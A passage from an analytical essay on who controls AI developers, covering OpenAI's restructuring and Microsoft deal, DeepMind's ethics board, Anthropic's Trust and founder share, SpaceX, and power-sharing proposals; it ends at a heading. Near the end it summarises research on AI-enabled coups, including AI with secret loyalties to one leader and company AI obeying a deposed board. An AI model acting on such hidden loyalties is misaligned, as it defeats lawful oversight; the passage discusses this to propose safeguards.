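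But in 2019 the cap barely reduced the returns investors could expect, because a hundredfold return looked remote. It would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which is also when investors would most want it removed. A founder's promise to give up control in ten years has the same commitment problem. OpenAI began to loosen the cap early. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise it by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times becomes about 620 times after ten years (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2).

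The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and gave them ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion in January 2026.

Whether the Foundation gained from this exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As a simplification, suppose the nonprofit would have received nothing until all investors reached their caps, and everything after that. If the caps add up to C and the company is worth V, the old terms give the nonprofit V − C and the new ones give it 0.26V. The old terms are better for it when

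V > C / 0.74, or about 1.35C.

If the caps came to $1 trillion, the Foundation would be better off under the new terms until the company was worth about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, it would have $1.3 trillion under the new terms, compared with $4 trillion under the old ones. A warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years would narrow the gap. The Foundation therefore gets more under the new terms if OpenAI does moderately well, but less if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for.

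### Nonprofit control and the firing of Altman

The nonprofit's directors tested their control in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive. Former directors later testified that they did so because of a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. The board had the legal power to remove him, but he returned to the post five days later.

Most employees had threatened to leave, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, came to support his return. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that people's ability to leave would be a weak check on whoever controlled the company. In 2023 employees' threat to leave was strong enough to overturn a board decision, but they used it to restore the chief executive.

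The nonprofit's formal rights survived this episode unchanged. But they gave it less power than they had seemed to, because a board that dismisses a popular chief executive still needs the company to be able to operate afterwards. Shareholders of a listed company rarely face this problem as severely, although a founder whose staff would leave with her has some of the same leverage.

### The 2025 restructuring

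In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit would keep shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but would no longer run it. OpenAI argued that it needed to raise money on ordinary terms.

The plan needed the acceptance of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the chief legal officers who oversee charities in those states. OpenAI abandoned this part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with both. Either could have blocked the restructuring, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. OpenAI was also under pressure to restructure, because recent investors had made part of their funding depend on it. Obsolete asked whether OpenAI now owed them $26.6 billion.

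The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025. Its main conditions were:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can order precautions, including a halt to the release of a model.
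- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other Foundation director must stay off it too.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

California also obtained OpenAI's commitment to remain in the state. Jeff Green moved The Trade Desk out of reach of Delaware's courts with a simple majority vote, but OpenAI would have to tell public officials before making a comparable change.

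The Foundation is like a founder with high-vote shares. It owns about a quarter of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but chooses the whole board. Unlike a founder, it has a legal duty to a public purpose, and its control has no end date because its supporters don't want it to end.

However, eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on the company's board at the restructuring. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. Altman was among the eight, and some of the others ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth. A parent organisation can't do much to restrain a company if its directors have already approved the company's decisions in their other role. The requirement for a second director who isn't on the company's board helps only a little, since two directors out of nine can't outvote the rest.

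### Microsoft and the declaration of AGI

OpenAI had made another promise that depended on a trigger. Its agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI published these terms, which were meant to keep a profit-seeking partner from getting the most powerful systems.

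This let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by its own declaration, so the two companies had opposite interests in how to interpret a term that nobody could measure. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's public definition of AGI was instead highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

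The companies renegotiated the terms as part of the 2025 restructuring.

| Term | Before October 2025 | Agreed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent expert panel must verify it |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | End at AGI | Last until 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | End at AGI | Last until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first |
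| Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI | Restricted | Alone or with other partners |

The AGI trigger became more credible because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could invoke it alone. It also came to matter less, since Microsoft would keep the models after AGI. In 2019 OpenAI had told the public that AGI would stay outside its commercial deals. By 2025 it had bargained away that protection in a negotiation with Microsoft, the company the protection was meant to restrain, and the public had no part in the negotiation. The fixed dates, however, are much easier to enforce than a judgement about AGI.

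### DeepMind's attempt to limit Google

Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he feared what would happen if Google controlled AGI through DeepMind, a London AI company it bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders had a related worry and tried to limit their new owner's power. Neither company published the terms, so most of what outsiders know comes from the press.

In 2019 *1843*, a magazine of *The Economist*, reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It said the agreement gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built, regardless of Google's ordinary rights as owner. Google confirmed that it had an ethics board but never named its members. Without the agreement's text, outsiders cannot tell how it defined AGI, who appointed the board or whether DeepMind could have enforced it in court.

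The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other options, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announced this to the staff. Instead, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

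DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google wanted to buy and they could refuse. Afterwards they depended on Google for money and computers, while their research was becoming more valuable to it. Google had little to gain from giving up control and, as far as the press reports show, had promised only to discuss doing so. The members of Intelsat also had only a promise to negotiate, but they could leave and keep their ground stations, whereas if DeepMind's founders resigned, Google would keep the company.

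### Which promises lasted

| Promise | Legal force | Who could change or drop it | Outside enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's temporary control, 2017 | An offer that nobody accepted | Musk | None | Talks failed |
| An elected governance board, 2016 | Statement of intent | OpenAI | None | Never created |
| Stop competing and assist, 2018 | Published principle | OpenAI | None with a clear right | Missing from the 2026 principles |
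| Profit cap, 2019 | Binding terms | The nonprofit and investors | Attorneys general | Removed in 2025 |
| Nonprofit control, 2019 | Binding terms and charity law | The nonprofit | Attorneys general | Kept in 2025, with conditions |
| No AGI for Microsoft | Contract | OpenAI and Microsoft | None for the public | Largely given up in 2025 |
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014 | Contract, according to the press | Google and DeepMind | Unknown | No independent oversight by 2021 |

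OpenAI dropped its statements of intent without a dispute. It didn't have to break a contract or win a vote, and there was no particular day on which anyone could have objected. Binding terms lasted better, but only one clearly survived. OpenAI lawfully removed or weakened two others, the profit cap and the limit on Microsoft's rights, because the people whose consent it needed stood to gain or accepted something in exchange.

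The nonprofit kept control because two attorneys general, who held no shares, could refuse OpenAI's plan to end it. OpenAI had already announced that plan, so its own commitment doesn't explain the result. The attorneys general had the same role as the unaffiliated shareholders at The Trade Desk in 2020, but they bargained harder. They still allowed OpenAI to remove the profit cap, which suggests that an outside enforcer mainly protects the terms it considers most important. This is a single case, and two officials with different priorities might have accepted the original plan.

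## Founder control at Anthropic and SpaceX

The seven founders of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, left OpenAI in 2020. In 2023 they promised to let a group of outsiders choose most of the company's directors, and by early 2026 the outsiders had that right. But before Anthropic went public in November 2026, the founders obtained a majority of the votes on almost everything else. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also went public that year. Its simpler structure leaves Musk in sole control.

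### A promise to hand over the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. Because that duty doesn't determine who the directors are, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would choose one of the five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones.

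All three were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project. David Berger also represented Jeff Green and proposed that founders settle the terms of any extension in advance.

The schedule avoided some weaknesses of OpenAI's promises. Nobody had to judge whether Anthropic was ready, and raising money, which makes control more valuable, would bring the handover closer. The trustees were also in place from the start, unlike the elected board that Altman described in 2016. And the founders committed while the company was young and they had less to lose.

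The trustees' independence was less secure. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees elect their successors for one-year terms, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask for information, but the company may withhold it for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' secrets. The company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust agreement. They all have a financial interest in Anthropic, whereas the Trust is supposed to look after everyone else as well.

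The 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the Trust's powers:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board.
- A large majority of shareholders could impose one without the trustees.

Morley and colleagues call the last route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required majority would rise over time, because they expected commitment to matter more as the technology became more powerful.

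But for three years, outsiders couldn't check how large that majority was, so they couldn't verify how strong the promise was. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its offering documents four days later.

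### A majority that lasted about a month

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's board had grown to seven seats and the Trust had the right to fill four of them. On 14 April the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined three earlier Trust appointees: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and software executive Jay Kreps. This gave the Trust's appointees a majority on the board. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, the company's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

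Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties. For more than four months, the Trust had the right to choose most of the board, but its appointees could not outvote the other directors if Amodei disagreed with them.

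Anthropic had delivered the right it promised within three years, and it was up to the trustees to fill the empty seat. Still, this handover is slower than one under an ordinary sunset clause, because the Trust has to find a suitable person for each seat, and any delay helps existing board members.

Zinner also notes that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If someone outside the Trust can refuse that approval, the trustees can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats.

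One of the five trustee positions was also empty when Anthropic completed its prospectus. The remaining trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which is allowed because the Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring the committee to be independent. So one of the founders learns in advance whom the trustees plan to add.

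### The founders' single share

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November and sold Class A shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's four other share classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
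| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share, and Founder LLC, the founders' jointly owned company, holds it. If the Class A shares carry A votes between them, the Class F share carries

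A × 50.1 / 49.9, or about 1.004A.

With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, the founders' stock carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, it carries about 12.05 billion, so new shares never dilute the founders' voting power. The arrangement resembles Palantir's, except that it gives the founders an outright majority. They can choose three directors and decide most other shareholder votes, but the Trust elects the other four directors.

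A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shareholders. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A shareholders favour it by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes then split 60–40, and the proposal passes. Class A shareholders therefore decide the outcome only when fewer than four of the seven founders agree.

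As founders leave, fewer people control the same 50.1%. Once three remain, two are enough to direct it, so the Amodei siblings could do so by themselves if both were among the last three.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. By these figures, each founder owns about 1.4% of the company and the seven together own about a tenth. If they keep the pledge, they will together own about 2%.

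Keeping that promise would reduce the founders' wealth but not their control. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of her shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven gave away that much, they would direct a majority of the votes while owning about 0.2% of the company.

By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, giving away shares while keeping control makes founder control more dangerous for the other shareholders. If the founders together own a tenth of the company, they gain from a decision that costs it less than ten times their private benefits, and if they own 2%, the limit rises to fifty times. But this calculation assumes a founder cares only about the shares she still owns. She may also want the charities that received her shares to do well, and after giving away most of her fortune she has less to gain personally from putting profit ahead of safety.

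A founder who donates shares may still control their votes. Rijo found that two charities had given Dario Amodei an irrevocable right to vote their Anthropic shares.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Commentators have disagreed about who can change the Trust's powers, partly because they were reading different documents. A blogger called loops read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, before the offering. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any power to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

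After reading Anthropic's prospectus in detail, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure is very difficult because several parties have to agree.

These accounts are compatible. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees can't veto changes to their own powers, but the founders need a majority of employees to agree to such changes. This would be a version of the 2023 failsafe. Mowshowitz's account is one reader's summary of complicated terms, though, and the strength of the check depends on how hard it is for the founders to win over that majority.

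The employees' votes come from their Class E shares. An employee who goes to work for a rival loses them, according to Rijo. That stops a competitor from gaining influence through former staff, but it also takes the vote away from anyone who joins another AI company because she thinks Anthropic has abandoned its mission.

Employees may be a weak safeguard against a popular founder. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned. If Anthropic's trustees appointed directors who dismissed Dario Amodei, employees might react the same way, and they could vote with the founders to curb the Trust instead of resigning. But many employees may have joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, and the founders would have to persuade them openly, whereas Jeff Green's own shares gave him nearly all the votes he needed in 2025.

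The Trust's influence is indirect even while its powers last. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who object to a product release can advise against it, or replace directors until the board stops it.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' votes as a way to insulate them from outside shareholders, and as their first extra voting power. Anthropic explained the arrangement by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The company warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt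 them financially.

It also gave two examples of such restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and decided not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. Shareholders focused on the next quarter might have objected to both decisions. But Anthropic made them before its founders had any extra votes, which weakens them as evidence that the founders needed the Class F share. The company's best reply is that it then had a small number of private investors who knew its aims when they invested, and a listed company faces more pressure.

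Ordinary shareholders get very little influence. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. They could see this before they bought, and nobody promised them control later, so they have less to complain about than The Trade Desk's shareholders did. People who never bought a share may be in a worse position, because they bear some of the risk if Anthropic makes a dangerous mistake and depend on trustees they cannot choose or remove.

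Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He also hadn't found any explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

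Mowshowitz has a different worry, that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but the four in office at the offering were known for work in other fields. Neil Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. They may be good at spotting a conflict of interest or resisting pressure, but they would probably have to rely on others, including Anthropic's own staff, to judge whether a model was safe.

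### What would end the founders' control

The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. A founder can lose her membership by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, or the others can remove her for "cause". Five of the seven would have to leave the LLC for the share to disappear, and none of them has to leave by a set date.

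A simple model gives a sense of the odds. If each founder has the same chance q of leaving in any year, independently of the others, her chance of leaving within ten years is p = 1 − (1 − q)^10. The chance that at least five of the seven leave is then

21p^5(1 − p)^2 + 7p^6(1 − p) + p^7.

| Each founder's chance of leaving per year | Chance that founder control ends within ten years |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2% |
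| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 54% |

All seven founders stayed for the first five years. If each had had a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance of all seven staying would have been only about 2.5% (0.9^35), so the lower rows probably overestimate how likely the founders are to leave. Departures may become more likely, since the founders can now sell shares and a serious quarrel could drive out several at once. Allowing for this, the chance that the trigger ends their control by late 2036 is perhaps 5–10%.

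Ya Libnan, describing an early copy of the prospectus, reports that the share begins to expire when two or fewer founders "or their successors" remain. If successors count toward that number, founder control could continue long after the founders themselves have left.

Ordinary shareholders would gain less from the end of the Class F share than from a normal sunset clause. They would elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, but the Trust would keep its four seats, and Class T has no end date. KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms. The groups would come up for election in different years, so shareholders might need three years to replace even the directors they could elect. The Trust would become the strongest force in the company, as Mowshowitz expects.

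### Musk's control of SpaceX

Ya Libnan observes that SpaceX's offering concentrated power in Musk, while Anthropic's spread it among seven people. Musk uses the older method of holding shares with ten votes each, so share sales or dilution could in principle end his voting majority.

In practice, a company can issue many new shares without its founder losing control. A founder who owns 40% of a company in ten-vote shares, while everyone else has one vote per share, has 87% of the votes. If the company then doubles its share count by issuing one-vote shares, the founder still has 71%.

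The extra votes would keep Musk in control of SpaceX even if his stake shrank to about 15%, as it has at Tesla. A 15% stake carries 64% of the votes at ten votes per share, whereas a 15% holder with one vote per share needs a great deal of support from others.

Musk has enough votes to choose SpaceX's board, so nobody can realistically remove him without his consent. At Anthropic, the Trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei if the trustees filled all four of the Trust's board seats and those directors agreed to do it. The founders and employees might then try to strip the Trust of its powers.

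| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the general votes | Seven founders, acting by majority | Musk |
| Who elects most of the board | The Trust | Musk |
| Effect of issuing new shares | None | Slowly reduces his votes |
| Time limit | None | None |
| What would end founder control | Fewer than three founders left for 90 days | Large sales, heavy dilution, death or a voluntary surrender |

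The usual case for founder control fits a rocket company well, because rockets take years to develop and often fail in testing. But Musk's votes at SpaceX now also cover xAI, and his success with rockets is only modest evidence that he should have sole control over advanced AI. Musk argued that he should initially control OpenAI because he was providing almost all the money. That argument is also weaker at a company that has raised money from the public.

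The chance that Musk's control of SpaceX ends by late 2036 is probably about one in ten. He is 55, and about one in ten American men of that age die within ten years, though the proportion is lower among the rich. Even his death might not give the other shareholders control if his heirs could keep the extra votes. He could also sell most of his stake or give up his votes, but he has shown little sign of wanting to do either. Because his control has no time limit, he never has to ask shareholders to extend it, as Green did, or explain why he should stay.

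## Proposals that AGI developers commit to sharing power

Neither Anthropic's founders nor Elon Musk has promised to give up control by a set date. Researchers have proposed commitments that AI developers and governments could make before AGI arrives. Some are commitments to share money (part of the profits), and others are to share access (the right to use the AI) or control (a say in what developers build and whom the AI obeys). A developer can share money and access generously and still keep all the control, just as Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares and still direct a majority of the votes.

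### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a way to share money. AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. The donation depends on profits as a percentage of the world's total output and works like an income tax:

| Profits as a percentage of world output | Donation from profits in this band |
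|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the proposal's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

The promise has a lower expected cost for a company that signs early, while such profits are still unlikely. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of ever earning them, the expected cost was about $650 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. At a 50% chance, the expected cost would be more than $32 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues also think signing early is safer legally, because American courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the directors approve it.

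They concede that taxing the profits might be better overall. But a few companies may be easier to persuade than a political majority, and the clause could send money abroad, which most taxes don't. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds another reason to share profits: generative AI draws its value from centuries of other people's work.

The clause has a measurable trigger, so nobody has to declare that AGI has arrived. However, a developer that kept its best AI for its own research might earn little and owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies could use accounting tricks or loopholes, and they do not specify who would distribute the money. A company that paid in full would still decide what to build and whom its AI obeyed.

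### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would share both money and some control by selling shares around the world. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he describes a version with a single American developer:

- People, governments and charities in any country can buy shares in the company, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country.
- Shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes. Anyone can buy one-vote shares, but the company could reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties could receive the 1,000-vote shares.
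- The American government sets safety rules and can block dangerous products, but promises not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it.
- The company puts some data centres abroad, which makes it harder for any one government to seize.

Bostrom expects property rights to hold up better than a new institution designed for AGI. Foreign investors would also have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. People in poor countries would have little influence under his model, but he thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives.

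Bostrom doesn't have great confidence in the model, which he calls "basically the status quo". He intends it only for the period before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic and SpaceX have since moved closer to the model by going public. Their offerings gave outsiders a claim on the profits but very little control.

The same could happen under Bostrom's share classes. If a founder held 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, she would need only about 0.1% (1/1,001) of the company for a majority of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrations and that votes and profits should ideally be spread widely. But his model sets no date for founders to give up their votes.

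The government makes the main promise in the model, which is not to take over the company. To make that promise believable, Bostrom suggests giving a group of countries cryptographic keys to the data centres. With nine countries, for example, the data centres could run only while at least four regularly sent approval, so any six could shut them down by withholding it. Such measures protect investors from the government, but they could also protect a founder who refused to step down, because the government is one of the few bodies strong enough to remove her.

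### A temporary international project

Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed that governments share control of AGI directly. Its report *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that other countries accepted American dominance of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, partly because the first terms were temporary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies the idea of temporary terms to all major new laws and institutions, which would expire unless renewed. The limit could be 20 years, for example, or a set amount of work done by computers, since AI might bring decades of change in a few years.

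Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty, which it presents as unfinished work whose details are probably wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. Its other main terms are:

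- AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. If necessary, an expert committee decides when it has arrived.
- The members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.
- The United States holds 52% of the equity and the other founders hold 15%. Countries that follow the rules share 10%, and other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23%, but companies get no votes.
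- Every founding member can shut down the data centres, half of which are in the United States. Each also holds part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them.

Non-member countries that stopped training advanced models could buy access to the project's AI, but the members could cut off any country that broke the rules. Such access is useful, but it depends on whoever has control.

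The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, while major decisions, including changes to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought all the equity on sale, only 77% of the total equity would carry votes, and the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It could then extend the temporary terms by itself. In Forethought's summary of the proposal, this would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need five partners, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

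The deadline may also come too late. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become so powerful that it could choose whether to return power to others. Five years after AGI, the other members might have only the shutdown switches and their parts of the model weights left to bargain with. The draft also has no provision for what happens if the members miss the deadline.

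Forethought has separately proposed a convention to be held before any country gains such a lead. The United States would promise to pause advanced AI development for a month once an expert panel declared the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI enormously speeds up technological progress, including its own development. Countries that also paused could send delegates to help draft treaties on subjects such as new weapons and the control of space resources. The panel should declare the explosion while other countries' threats, such as withholding essential equipment, are still effective.

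The United States could ignore the treaties once it had pulled ahead. Forethought replies that it might choose to honour them, and that the treaties could include ways to enforce them, such as moving further development into an international project. Choosing to honour them depends on goodwill, and enforcement through a project works only if the project begins before the United States can do without its partners.

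### How the proposals compare

| | Windfall Clause | Open global investment | Draft treaty | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Profits above 0.1% of world output | None for founders | Five years after AGI, or 2045 | Experts declare a threshold |
| Recipient | A distributor not yet chosen | Anyone who can buy shares | An organisation that doesn't exist yet | Treaty bodies that don't exist yet |
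| Who can change the terms | Depends on the contract | Holders of most votes, and governments | Members with two-thirds of the votes | Mainly the United States |
| Enforcer | Courts, if the contract is strong enough | Courts, governments and perhaps foreign key holders | Members with switches and parts of the weights | Other countries, while their threats still work |
| What the holder gains by staying | Most of an enormous profit | Control with a small stake | American dominance of AGI | A lead that may become permanent |

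Of these proposals, only open global investment has a recipient that already exists, but it doesn't require founders to hand over anything. The treaty and the convention would both need experts to decide when AI had crossed a defined threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft gave a similar job to a panel in 2025. The more depends on such a decision, the harder each side will try to influence it. A strict definition also delays the handover, and by the time AI can do nearly every job more cheaply than people, whoever controls it may no longer need anyone's cooperation.

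### How AGI could weaken enforcement

In the condition for giving up control, K < pL + R, AGI could raise K, the value of keeping control, and lower p, the chance of enforcement, at the same time. Suppose that enforcement would take away a founder's control and cost her another $40 billion, so L = K + 40, and that resisting costs her $30 billion in any case, so R = 30. She then hands over only if

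p > (K − 30) / (K + 40).

| Illustrative amounts, in $ billion | Well before AGI | Close to AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, the value of keeping control | 40 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Chance of enforcement needed | 12.5% | 56% | 93% |
| Actual chance of enforcement | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| pL + R | 94 | 126 | 134 |
| Her choice | Hands over | Hands over | Keeps control |

Even if the chance of enforcement stayed at 80% after AGI, she would keep control, because pL + R would be only $862 billion. As K grows, fines and damage to her reputation matter less, and only near-certain enforcement would make her leave.

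Enforcement could become less likely if AI replaces the people who carry out court orders. Employees now change passwords, banks freeze accounts and police remove those who refuse to leave. If AI does this work and obeys the founder, an order against her may have no effect. Forethought warns that after AGI a chief executive could ignore the board and the largest shareholders.

In research summarised by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three dangers that could lead to an AI-enabled coup. AI could be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, it could have secret loyalties, or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that helps it seize power. Possible safeguards include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, testing it for hidden loyalties and limiting even senior executives' access. Without such safeguards, a new board could have the legal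 right to run the company while the company's AI still obeyed the old board.

### What could keep enforcement possible

A founder could hand over control early, while courts still have power over her. But if she foresees AGI, control is already worth more to her than its present benefits. Suppose those benefits are worth $40 billion and she sees a 30% chance that control will later be worth $1 trillion. K, the value of control to her, is then about $340 billion, and she hands it over only if enforcement is at least 82% likely. An automatic clause backed by a court could meet that demanding standard before AGI. After AGI, enforcement would have to be at least 93% likely.

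The founder would also depend on others for some time. Forethought expects the supply of chips to limit AI progress early in an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make chips or the equipment needed to produce them, and new factories take a long time to build, so these countries could threaten to cut off supplies. A company's own government has even more power over it. Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the government can watch the company and take it over. But a government that takes over the company may itself become impossible to remove from power.

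Staff could refuse to work for a founder who broke her promise, but this check will weaken as AI takes over their work. Staff may also side with the person the board wants to remove, as OpenAI's employees did.

Competition among several developers would make control of any one of them less valuable. If it kept K at $300 billion after AGI instead of $1 trillion, the required chance of enforcement would fall from 93% to 79%. But Bostrom notes that a developer with rivals close behind has less time to make its AI safe.

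The founder may also want unlimited power less than these numbers suggest. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines two great powers with equal chances of winning a race for AGI. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets one. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, racing is worth only as much to it as 100 guaranteed units, so both should much prefer an early deal that gives each 5,000.

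The same assumption makes the deal easier to enforce. Suppose the stronger side gets 5,000 units under the deal and could later break it to take all 10,000, but would end up with one unit if enforcement succeeded. If it valued every unit equally, it would keep the deal only if enforcement was at least 50% likely to succeed. If it cared about orders of magnitude, a 7.5% chance would be enough, because 5,000 units would already be almost as good as 10,000.

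This argument applies better to wealth than to control. Half of an enormous fortune can satisfy almost any personal need, but someone who wants to outrank everyone else, or thinks nobody else can be trusted with AGI, may not accept half the power.

### A model clause

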